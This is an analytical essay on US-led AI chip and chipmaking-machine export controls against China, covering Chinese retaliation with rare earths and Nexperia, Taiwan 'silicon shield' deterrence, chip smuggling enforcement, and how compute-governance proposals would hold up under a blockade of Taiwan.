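Japan in 1941 is the only case in which the target had no real substitute for the embargoed good, oil, and it went to war. The Soviet Union in 1982 could buy pipeline equipment from other willing suppliers, and Japan in 2010 could use less of the rare earths it was denied. CoCom looks most like the chip controls, because it restricted access to an advancing technology for decades, and the target fell further behind without ever running out.

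The five cases were chosen because people still talk about them, so they are not a fair sample. *Economic Warfare and Sanctions Since 1688* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2026) draws on a wider set and reaches a compatible conclusion, that economic pressure needs a lot of time and either force or a credible threat of force behind it. The exceptions are small countries. Threats of sanctions worked quickly against Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925, but neither could have fought the great powers, so they are poor comparisons for China.

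### Whether Olson's argument applies to AI chips

A country short of AI chips can divert many of them from inessential uses, such as recommending videos, generating advertisements and answering trivial questions. A training run on 100,000 accelerators would take about 2% of the stock that CSIS projected for China at the end of 2025. Many of those chips are weak, and gathering them would be slow because they are spread across data centres with different owners. But a government that badly wanted one large cluster could probably assemble it, as Germany managed to find bearings for its tanks.

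Chinese firms can also make up for lower-quality chips by using more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable rack of the time held 72. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the Huawei system delivered about 1.7 times as much computing power and used almost four times as much electricity. This is a reasonable trade for China, which generates far more electricity than any other country. The system is weaker evidence of self-reliance, because SemiAnalysis also found that Huawei had relied on processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Galeev and Sastry think TSMC may have made millions of restricted chips for Huawei despite the controls.

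Better algorithms are another substitute, because they cut the compute needed for a given capability. They help a target state reach a fixed goal, such as a model that can find software flaws, but they don't help much in a race, because the leader can usually use the same algorithms on more chips.

Chips differ most from the food Olson studied in that no number of chips is enough in a race for the best AI model, whereas a British adult needed roughly the same number of calories whatever Germans were eating. Olson's argument therefore applies well to a government that wants AI for particular military or civilian tasks, and poorly to one that wants to lead in AI.

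The ball-bearing example is a poor guide to what happens inside a fab, because an economy can do without some of its ball bearings, but a wafer needs every production step, in order. No other technology in commercial use matches EUV at printing the finest patterns, and multi-patterning with DUV becomes more wasteful with each new generation. Much of the skill needed is also tacit, so engineers learn it by running the machines and can't get it from documents. The 1987 panel's explanation of Soviet failure rests on the same point. China is trying to get around this by recruiting people who already have the skill.

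### How far China has got

Chinese companies have made the most progress in chipmaking tools other than lithography machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that they now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition. This comparison makes them look somewhat stronger than they are, since KLA mainly makes inspection machines, but it is consistent with ChinaTalk's high rating of Chinese tools for these two steps.

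China has begun producing its own immersion DUV scanners and is moving towards limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). James puts the planned output at five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML.

Five machines could produce more than that ratio implies. If each ran at about 137 wafers an hour, half the speed of a fast ASML scanner, and worked 60% of the time, it would make about 720,000 exposures a year. If an advanced wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, the five machines could process about 90,000 wafers a year. At 25 working AI processors per wafer, that would be more than two million processors.

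The figure of 25 good processors may be too high, because small errors add up over many exposures, as they do on a worn scanner. If each of the 40 exposures ruined 5% of the chips, only 13% would survive. China's new scanners are likely to align patterns less accurately than ASML's, so their quality will probably limit China's output more than their number. A fab could use the Chinese scanners for less demanding layers and save its ASML machines for the critical ones, which would also make foreign spare parts last longer.

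The most advanced Chinese chip at the end of 2025 was Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor made by SMIC. *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis's judgment that it performed like a three-year-old flagship Android phone. The CIA estimated a larger gap for Soviet chips, eight to nine years, though a phone's performance is an imperfect measure of chipmaking.

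The number of AI chips is less certain. Kessler's figure for Huawei in 2025 was at most 200,000. Bloomberg reported that September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 for 2025. Even if Huawei met its plan, 600,000 chips would equal about 4% of the accelerators that CSIS projected for the United States a year earlier, and each would be weaker than Nvidia's best. Memory may limit Huawei as much as lithography does, because the United States has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024 and Chinese makers are still learning to produce it.

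China's work on EUV is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In August 2026, James still described a prototype that had produced no chips. In October, Jo was similarly cautious about Beijing's claims of a breakthrough (*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, 2026).

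Also in October, a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source at a trade fair. According to the Ukrainian site Internetua, the company said that 90% of its components were Chinese and that mass production was three to five years away, which would be between late 2029 and late 2031. Companies tend to be optimistic at trade fairs. A scanner also needs extremely smooth mirrors, a stage that moves the wafer with nanometre accuracy, and materials that react properly to the light.

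ASML delivered its first EUV demonstration machines to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers began using EUV in mass production in 2019. At the same pace, a Chinese prototype finished in 2025 would lead to mass production in 2038. China should be faster, because it knows the method works and has hired people who helped develop it. Even if it took half as long, mass production would not begin until 2031 or 2032.

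## Whether mutual dependence restrains retaliation and war

Even if China cannot build its own EUV machines until the 2030s, it can withhold goods that other countries need. The sixth condition for chip leverage is that the target cannot or will not respond to denial with an equally painful embargo, or with force. The embargo part of this condition already looks doubtful, because China has restricted exports of several metals since 2023, and in 2025 Washington and The Hague suspended or withdrew three of their own measures within weeks or months of Chinese retaliation. As for force, the best-known argument for restraint is that China has good reasons not to capture TSMC's fabs, but those reasons are much weaker when applied to blockading or destroying them.

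### China's controls on metals

China has tightened its export controls in steps, usually soon after the United States tightened its own. Phenomenal World (2024) describes China's export licences for gallium and germanium as retaliation. Beijing announced its ban on selling those metals to American buyers one day after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in December 2024.

| Start | Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
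|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, whoever the buyer | In force |
| December 2024 | No goods with possible military uses for the US military | In force |
| December 2024 | No gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, and for foreign products containing Chinese ones | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

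China's suspensions of its export controls are short. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that Beijing extended the pause on the gallium ban by only two months, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban on exports to military users stayed in force throughout. Beijing also extended the pause on the October 2025 rules by two months while it negotiated a trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the April 2025 licence requirements still cover dysprosium and terbium, which go into the strong magnets in electric cars and missiles.

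The gallium and germanium controls have done little measurable damage. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a total Chinese ban on both metals would reduce American output by about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01%. Traders also found ways around the bans. In the five months from December 2024, the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. AI processors are silicon chips, so a gallium shortage would affect radar, phone radios and some power supplies first.

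The rare-earth licences hurt much more. China's exports of rare-earth magnets in May 2025 fell by about three quarters from a year earlier, because officials were slow to approve applications. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week for lack of magnets. In late May Washington stopped American firms from selling chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after Beijing agreed to process magnet licences faster.

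The October 2025 rules went further and copied an American technique. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export any product in which Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of the value. Beijing also said it would review case by case any sale for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, which includes all leading AI chips. Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that a return of these rules could halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighters. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce before the rules took full effect, and Washington suspended a rule that had extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it.

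These bargains also covered tariffs and farm goods, so they do not prove that rare earths alone changed American policy. But the software reversal is hard to explain without rare earths. China withheld them, Washington responded by withholding software, one of its best chokepoint goods, and supplies of both resumed within about six weeks. Washington kept its controls on lithography machines throughout. So far, retaliation has done more to protect China from new measures than to remove old ones.

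### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes very simple chips, most of which cost less than a dollar, for things like airbag controllers and window switches. S&P Global (2025) put its share of the market for one main type of car chip at only about 5% by revenue, but much higher by number of chips.

At the end of September 2025, a new US rule extended the export restrictions on Wingtech to its subsidiary Nexperia. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia's main decisions a day later, and a Dutch court suspended its Chinese chief executive. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, as Macau Daily Times' *What to know about the crisis at chipmaker Nexperia* recounts. That plant had supplied about 70% of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China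 Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

Tom's Hardware's *Europe's carmakers warn of chip shortage as Nexperia halts China-bound wafer shipments* reported that some carmakers had only a few weeks of chips in stock. Carmakers cannot quickly switch to another firm's chip because testing and approving a substitute can take months to a year, according to AllMind's *How the Nexperia chip crisis upended auto supply chains*, an automated news summary. Nissan and Honda cut production, and the parts maker Bosch shortened working hours.

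Honda told investors in November 2025 that it would lose about 110,000 cars and 150 billion yen, or nearly $1 billion, because of the shortage. Nexperia's sales to all its customers come to about $2 billion a year. Beijing began to exempt civilian orders from the block after only about five weeks. The Dutch government suspended its own order on 19 November.

Beijing did not win everything, as Wingtech has still not recovered control of Nexperia. CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026) reports that the court kept its measures in place and in February 2026 ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run.

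Nexperia also used its own chokepoint when it stopped shipping finished wafers to Dongguan. According to AllMind, the plant's output fell by only about 14% because it could use its stocks and buy elsewhere. The Chinese unit was mass-producing chips on new 300-millimetre wafers less than 11 months after losing its supply, its top executive told China Daily (*Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, 2026). China Daily is state-owned and the executive had a product to launch, but Nexperia agrees that the new supply chain exists. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is claiming $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others for setting it up.

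These chips are among the easiest to make, so the speed of this recovery doesn't show how fast China could replace EUV machines. It does suggest how badly a small supplier can hurt a large industry. *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) similarly argues that a small trade flow can matter a great deal for weapons if it contains a certified component that nobody can replace soon.

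### How long each side would be short

ASML uses rare earths in its lithography machines, so China's October 2025 export controls threatened the most important chokepoint. Roger Dassen, its finance chief, said the company held the materials it needed for "the next couple of months", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*. ASML has long lead times and buys well ahead.

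ASML's buffer is small. If it amounts to 60 days of normal use and refiners outside China could supply a tenth of what ASML needs, it would last 67 days (60 / 0.9). It would last 120 days if half of the usual supply still arrived, through licences or third countries. New refineries usually take years. If they took two, which is a guess, a 90% cut would leave ASML short for about 22 months.

The real shortage would probably be much milder, because ASML needs small amounts and could outbid almost anyone, as chipmakers did for helium. Money would help less if Chinese officials checked who the final user was, though small, valuable cargoes are easy to smuggle. A shortage would stop ASML from building new machines well before it stopped fabs from using the machines they have. TSMC would keep making AI chips but struggle to expand.

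The two sides' shortages look roughly like this if each cut-off were complete or nearly so:

| Withheld good | Who runs short | Stock | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips packaged in Dongguan | Carmakers | A few weeks | Months to a year |
| Nexperia's wafers | Its Dongguan plant | Probably a few months | Under 11 months |
| Rare earths | ASML | About two months | Perhaps two years or more |
| Scanner parts and service | Advanced Chinese fabs | Perhaps a year, after stockpiling | Several years |
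| EUV machines | Chinese fabs | None | 2030 or later |

China's longest shortages last longer than those of the controlling states, which favours the controlling states in a contest over the most advanced chips. But China's retaliation works faster and reaches more people. An idle car plant is in the news within days, while a worn scanner that makes a Chinese fab lose more chips is a problem for engineers and planners. The Dutch government held out against Chinese retaliation for about seven weeks.

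Europe's position is probably getting worse. Ülgen (2026), in *From Trade Dependence to Geopolitical Leverage*, finds that the EU's most worrying imports are those whose suppliers are becoming more concentrated and harder to replace. Chinese arms manufacturers also rely far less on European inputs than European ones rely on Chinese inputs. For example, France supplies only 1.2% of the Chinese arms industry's intermediate inputs, according to *European Defence Readiness* (2025).

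Because trade restrictions hurt both sides, both have held back to some extent. Beijing allowed licensed magnet exports, exempted civilian chips and suspended its broadest rules before they took full effect. Its temporary ban on helium exports in July 2026 was probably meant to protect its own users. But each truce has had a fixed end date and has either expired or come close to expiring, and a chip policy that needs renewing every two months gives Washington little to offer in a long-term agreement on AI.

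### The silicon shield

The idea that trade prevents wars is old, and Taiwan's version of it is called the "silicon shield". The journalist Craig Addison made the name popular in a 2001 book, as the Pulaski Foundation recounts. The argument runs as follows:

1. Taiwan makes chips that the rest of the world needs and cannot soon get elsewhere.
2. A war would stop that production.
3. China would lose chips that its own factories depend on.
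4. The United States would lose them too, and would therefore fight to protect the island.
5. Beijing knows this, so it does not attack.

The claim that America would fight is the weakest part of the argument. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) notes that economic dependence does not automatically produce a reliable military commitment. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, argued in late 2022 that the shield is a weak deterrent because Beijing might accept enormous losses if it thought it would otherwise lose its chance at unification. The same paper argued that the fabs were a poor reason to invade, since a captured plant would soon run out of American and allied supplies.

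### The network as the deterrent

In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) base a new argument on the weakness of a captured fab. They compare the chip industry to the *testudo*, a Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. TSMC relies on ASML, American design software and Japanese chemicals, and ASML relies on two German companies, Trumpf for lasers and Zeiss for optics.

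Pham and Scholten argue that if China invaded, it could take only the part of this network in Taiwan. The other countries would cut off their supplies, the fabs would stop, and China could not replace the missing supplies. China would also lose its remaining access to foreign technology. They think that if TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, the incentives would favour an invasion, because China could seize the plants and run them.

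This improves on the older shield because it does not need the United States to fight, only several governments to refuse to supply an aggressor. It also explains why some trade fails to deter. Oil and farmland remain usable after an army seizes them, and Russia found other buyers for much of its energy after 2022. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made a similar point in August 2022 when he said "Nobody can control TSMC by force" (Collins and Erickson 2023, *Silicon Hegemon*).

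Not everyone in China accepts that TSMC's plants would be worthless if seized. Defense Priorities quotes a Chinese economist who said in 2022 that China "must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. One economist's view may not be the government's, but the prospect of capturing useless plants deters China only if its leaders believe it.

### The evidence from past crises

Pham and Scholten tested the wider theory in *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (*Review of International Political Economy*, 2026). They studied all international crises and used qualitative comparative analysis to examine which ones escalated. They also included a case study of the chip industry and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

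In QCA, the researcher records whether each case has certain features, such as heavy trade in intermediate goods, and looks for combinations that regularly go with an outcome. Unlike a regression, QCA does not estimate how much a factor adds to the risk of war. *Consistency* is the share of cases with the combination that had the outcome. *Coverage* is the share of cases with the outcome that had the combination. In an invented example, if 10 crises involved countries joined by complex supply chains and 9 of them did not escalate, consistency is 0.9. If a total of 60 crises did not escalate, coverage is 9 / 60 = 0.15. The pattern would be dependable but would account for few of the peaceful outcomes.

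The study concludes that complex supply chains promote peace on the whole and that moving production home can make war more likely. This is useful evidence that trade is not all alike, but weak evidence about Taiwan. Countries with dense supply chains are often rich allies with other reasons not to fight. The study also looks only at disputes that had already become crises, so it leaves out any that trade prevented from starting. No past crisis involved two nuclear powers and a single island that made most of the world's best chips, so for Taiwan the argument rests mainly on the case study.

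### States that expect to lose access

The political scientist Dale Copeland offers the most serious theoretical objection. His *trade-expectation theory*, as Pham and Scholten summarise it, holds that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A state that depends heavily on imports and expects to lose them has a reason to fight, as Japan did in 1941 after losing American oil.

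A small model makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose trade is worth *V* to a state if it continues and costs the state *C* if it stops. If *p* is the probability that it continues, the expected value of staying at peace is

p × V − (1 − p) × C.

War is attractive to a state when it is worth more than peace. For a state that gains 100 if trade continues, loses 50 if trade is cut off, and values war at 20, peace is worth 70 if it thinks trade is 80% likely to continue, but only 10 if it thinks 40%. The state prefers war whenever it puts that likelihood below about 47%, even if the volume of trade hasn't changed.

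Pham and Scholten reply that war would be worth less to China than it was to Japan, because Japan could hope to capture oil but China cannot capture the chip network. If *W*, the value of war, were −30 instead of 20, the state would prefer war only when *p*, the chance of continued trade, fell below about 13%. This argument works for goods that China still expects to buy. It works less well for EUV machines because *p* is already close to zero, so the deterrent has to come from the rest of China's trade.

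A dependent state can also escalate without going to war. *Global Value Chains, Risk Perception, and Economic Statecraft*, published by the University of California research institute IGCC, argues that policymakers in the more dependent country often take more risks to avoid losing even more of a scarce input. It gives the example of South Korea, which threatened to end a military intelligence pact with Japan after Japan tightened controls on exports of chipmaking chemicals in 2019, even though Korean fabs needed the chemicals.

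### Attacking without capturing

A captured fab that produces nothing would be useless to a government that wanted the chips for itself, but it would still serve one that wanted to keep them from a rival. China could cut off a rival's supply by bombing the fabs or by a blockade, which CSIS calculates would shut them down for lack of electricity in about two months.

Pham and Scholten reply that supply chains can deter these measures as well, though less effectively than they deter an invasion. Trouble in Taiwan would spread through the whole industry, so every country in it would have a reason to act against China. They add that the threat works only if governments state beforehand which Chinese actions would bring retaliation and what China would have to reverse to end it. No government has published such a list for chips. The threat is also weaker than it was, because the controlling states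 have already withheld EUV machines, the best accelerators and much other equipment.

Collins and Erickson describe a third possibility, in which China gets the fabs intact without invading. In their hypothetical 2027 scenario, Chinese forces hold live-fire exercises around Taiwan for three months and make ships and aircraft stop at Chinese ports for inspection. Insurers warn shipping lines away, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. A Chinese state fund then offers to buy 51% of the company, which would cost about $153 billion at the lower valuation, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island if Taipei agrees.

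Collins and Erickson call a Chinese acquisition of TSMC a low-probability event, and the share prices are out of date. It matters because of what the allies might do next. The network deters an invader because the other countries would cut off supplies. After an acquisition, though, the plants would still be running, and their customers would include Apple and Nvidia. Collins and Erickson think it very plausible that American allies, and powerful interests inside the United States, would refuse to cut off a Chinese-owned TSMC because the cost to their own economies would be so high.

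Beijing's control would still have limits. Engineers could refuse to work, or work slightly badly, which is enough to ruin advanced chips. American courts might also invalidate forced sales, since American investors held 41% of the shares traded in Taiwan when Collins and Erickson wrote. They suggest giving Taiwan's government a "golden share" with a veto over any takeover, which would be a cheap precaution.

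### How chip controls change the cost of war

Threatening to withhold chips deters a country only while it still receives them. Pham and Scholten argue that American controls have weakened this deterrent in peacetime, because China has had to replace foreign inputs anyway and would lose less by fighting. The earlier compute example supports their argument, since losing Taiwan's chips hurt China more than the states imposing controls only when China was importing many chips.

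Pham and Scholten therefore want narrower controls, with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. They would also spread production among allies instead of moving it all to the United States, because the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan if it made its own chips, and China would have less reason to leave Taiwan alone if it were self-sufficient.

Supporters of the controls can answer that China would lose access to far more than AI chips in a war. China imported about $385 billion worth of chips in 2024, more than it spent on crude oil, and most are ordinary kinds that the controls don't cover. Controls may also slow the modernisation of China's armed forces, which would lower its chances of winning.

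Pham and Scholten concede that their case depends on timing. If the danger of war is concentrated in the next few years, a technological lead now may be worth more than dependence later. They also criticize Washington for inconsistency, because easing the rules on design software in 2025 and on the H200 in 2026 weakens the lead and still encourages China to develop substitutes. That criticism seems right whenever the danger of war is greatest.

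### A rival close to decisive AI

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that AI could turn the shield into a reason to attack. America's lead in AI rests on chips made in Taiwan. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, cutting off the supply of those chips would be one way to prevent it. They would also have reason to hurry, because TSMC is building fabs in Arizona. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

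The compute example gives a rough idea of what such an attack would gain. In the case where chips arrive three times as fast, losing Taiwan cuts the lead after two years from a factor of 5.3 to 2.9. That narrows the lead by about seven months if algorithms improve threefold a year, and by about two months if they improve sixtyfold. The attack would delay the United States more than it would help China catch up. After two years the controlling states would have 130 units of compute instead of 400, equivalent to losing about a year of algorithmic progress at the slow rate, or a little over three months at the fast one.

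Gaining a few months would hardly justify war with a nuclear power unless Beijing thought those months would decide who controlled the most powerful technology in history. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick give several reasons to doubt that Beijing thinks this. China has concentrated on using AI in industry and robotics, its economy has been fragile, and corruption scandals have raised doubts about its army. They also stress that Taiwan is above all a political question for Beijing. Their argument is best read as a warning that American officials who publicly say AI will bring permanent dominance, and who ration the chips it needs, are giving Beijing a motive for war that it might not otherwise have.

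### Goldstein's "silicon trap"

A silicon shield that worked by drawing in the United States would also expose Americans to war. Lyle Goldstein, an Asia specialist at Defense Priorities, makes this argument in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026). He notes that TSMC is spending about a quarter of a trillion dollars on ten American plants. He welcomes the factories but fears they will give the United States a large economic stake in protecting Taiwan, and that the investment may come to look like a bribe. Taiwanese officials already tell Americans that the island is "indispensable". Goldstein thinks guarding TSMC's fabs cannot justify fighting a highly motivated nuclear power close to its own coast.

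Pham and Scholten expect nearly the opposite, that making chips in America will weaken Washington's interest in Taiwan. The disagreement is probably about timing. When Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote, chips from Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, so the new plants will tie the two countries together for some years. That tie will weaken once packaging and research move too.

The cost estimates support Goldstein. Bloomberg estimates that a war involving American forces would cost the world twice as much as a blockade answered with sanctions, so chips would be a bad reason to turn a blockade into a war. Americans who want to defend Taiwan usually give other reasons too, including its democracy and the trust of allies such as Japan. But if Beijing concluded that Washington would not fight over chips, a blockade would look less risky, and the controlling states would have to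 rely on sanctions to get TSMC's fabs running again.

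## How each compute-governance proposal fares when trade routes are cut

A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would weaken some chip policies far more than others. The controlling states could still refuse to sell chips and machines, but their offers of new chips would stop within weeks. Any treaty that relied on foreign inspectors would probably stop working just as quickly. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz has barely affected any of these policies. How much a policy weakens depends on how many of the six conditions (inputs, passage, Taiwan, upkeep, time and reply) it needs.

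### How governments catch smuggled chips

Chip controls begin by requiring exporters to find out who will use the chips and where, and to apply for a licence if the buyer is Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the licence requirement covers firms outside China with a Chinese parent company.

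Customs officers in transit hubs make some of the physical checks. In 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips that are exported from the country or pass through it. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that on 15 October 2026, officers found 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million, declared as electric components, in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) describes a similar seizure of 72 servers in June. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that officials linked at least five cases to the same network and valued the chips at more than 100 million ringgit (about $24 million) in total.

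Trade records suggest a much larger flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is about 130 times the value of the five seizures, though this ratio is only a rough guide because two countries' trade figures rarely match exactly and some of the seizures came later. Even so, customs officers seem to be catching very little.

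Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes the most careful public estimate of the total computing power smuggled into China. It combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that indictments and news investigations say were diverted, then adjusts for false reports and undetected cases. The second uses the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. The combined median is 660,000 "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. (One equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022.) The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion.

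The small size of the cargo is part of the difficulty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled. Installed in servers, they would fill about 76 large freighter aircraft, or less than one flight a week over two years.

Investigators do better after the goods have shipped, since catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports that American police arrested the owner of a Californian technology company in October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that the alleged shipments passed through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. A conviction might deter others, but it would not recover the servers.

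Enforcement of this kind depends on good records and on cooperation from transit countries, and a lot of smuggling still gets through. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China would have had about a third less computing power at the end of 2025 without smuggling.

### Refusing chips and selling them

If Washington only wants to keep chips from China, China must be slow to replace them (the time condition) and its retaliation must be bearable (the reply condition). If Washington wants to trade chips for a change in Chinese conduct, it also needs inputs, safe passage for shipments and Taiwan's fabs so that it can deliver the chips.

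The Hormuz closure damaged neither use of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents, while the strait was largely shut. That is three times the median estimate of the total computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

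A blockade of Taiwan would end legal chip sales to China quickly, possibly without a new decision in Washington. The January 2026 rule on chips such as the H200 covers only exports from the United States, and the seller must certify that American supply is sufficient, according to Baker McKenzie, a law firm. No seller could honestly certify that while American cloud companies were short of chips. The rule also requires a chip made in Taiwan to travel to the United States, pass a test in an American laboratory and then cross the Pacific again.

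During a blockade of Taiwan, smuggling would probably shift to used chips. Few new chips would leave the island, so the accelerators already in Southeast Asian data centres would become much more valuable. Customs checks and visits to data centres would therefore matter more than they do now.

Washington would still control rented computing power. Chinese companies train models on chips they rent in foreign data centres, so the chips never need to enter China. The November 2026 rule on renting applies once a data centre supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 chip has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has received the chips. It will probably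 hurt Chinese companies that train models in Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

A government can allow or forbid the rental of cloud computing power without moving any cargo. This makes rental the best remaining form of leverage during a blockade, although a war could damage the undersea cables that carry the data. Rented computing power could matter a good deal to China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a total for China of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including estimated use of Western clouds. Epoch AI's figures, which leave out computing power abroad, imply a little under 2 million. The two estimates may be for different dates, so the difference is only a rough indication of how much China rents.

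If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, the controlling states would lose most of their new chips for years, but their remaining output might still exceed China's. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Most of the American chips come from Taiwanese fabs. If 90% of the American total were lost, the remaining 689,000 would still be 4 to 11 times Huawei's output. The invented compute-lead example, in which both sides made equal amounts once Taiwan's output was lost, therefore looks pessimistic. But the comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and assumes that American firms could package the chips somewhere else.

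Congress may remove part of this bargaining power anyway. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, one of the three export-control bills in the defence package, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. During the ban, no president could offer those chips in a negotiation.

### Machine controls

Controls on chipmaking machines depend mostly on upkeep, time and the controlling states' ability to withstand a Chinese embargo on rare earths. They depend far less on shipping than chip production does, so closing a strait in the Gulf makes little difference to them.

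If China blockaded Taiwan, the Dutch and American governments could impose a service ban, stopping parts and engineers from reaching Chinese fabs. The ban would probably take a year or more to do serious damage, and Taiwan's fabs would lose electricity within weeks, so it couldn't end the blockade in time to keep them running. Beijing might still consider a ban when deciding whether to blockade Taiwan, since the damage to Chinese fabs would continue after shipping resumed.

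Export controls on chipmaking machines would become more powerful if a war destroyed the fabs. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024. If TSMC lost a hypothetical 150 EUV machines, ASML would need about 3.4 years to replace them at that rate, even if it sold none to anyone else. The governments that license ASML's exports would strongly influence who rebuilt first, though mainly among friendly countries, because China already can't buy the machines.

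China would have an unusually good chance to retaliate at that moment, because ASML would be trying to expand and would need more of the rare earths that China refines. China's own DUV fabs might also be running, and their chips would make up a much larger share of world output than they do today.

### Tracking and on-chip limits

Chip tracking needs open trade while makers are introducing it, because chips with the new mechanism have to replace or outnumber the old ones. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued and makers fitted a tracking mechanism to every new chip, the share of the world's computing power with the mechanism after *t* years would be

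1 − 2.5^(−t),

assuming that nobody retired the old chips.

| Time since makers began fitting the mechanism | Share of computing power that has it |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 37% |
| 1 year | 60% |
| 2 years | 84% |
| 3 years | 94% |

Fast growth helps tracking because chips without the mechanism soon become a small part of the total. If a blockade began six months after new chips started to include the mechanism and ended most new production, the share of chips that have it would stay not far above 37% until the fabs recovered. Chips without the mechanism would also become more valuable, especially to anyone who wanted to avoid attention.

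Tracking also needs a working network. Barnett wants chips to work only if they securely report their location, because officials can't rely on a mechanism that an owner can disable. If a cable broke, a strict version would shut down law-abiding operators' data centres, but a version that let chips run without contact would also let smugglers run them offline. A grace period of several weeks might be a reasonable compromise, though in a war near Taiwan the cables could stay broken for longer.

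Some monitoring doesn't require new hardware. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms and finds that cloud companies' billing records and electricity readings are usable today. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only in data centres that were cooperating. Counting computations on the chip still needs years of research. Ansari also argues that the realistic goal is hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because a determined state could probably break any lock. Someone has to visit the site to examine a seal, so this approach also depends on inspectors being able to enter the country.

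Closing a distant strait like Hormuz would leave chip tracking intact, while a blockade of Taiwan would freeze its coverage at the level already reached. Destroying the fabs would freeze coverage for longer, but would also give governments a chance to require the tracking mechanism in every chip from the replacement plants.

### A monitored limit on training

An international limit on large training runs depends less on coercion than the other proposals, because China and the United States would both agree to it and neither would rely on the other's machines breaking down. The limit still requires chip production to stay concentrated enough for inspectors to track new chips, and inspectors must be able to travel. It also requires trust, which is not among the six conditions for chip leverage.

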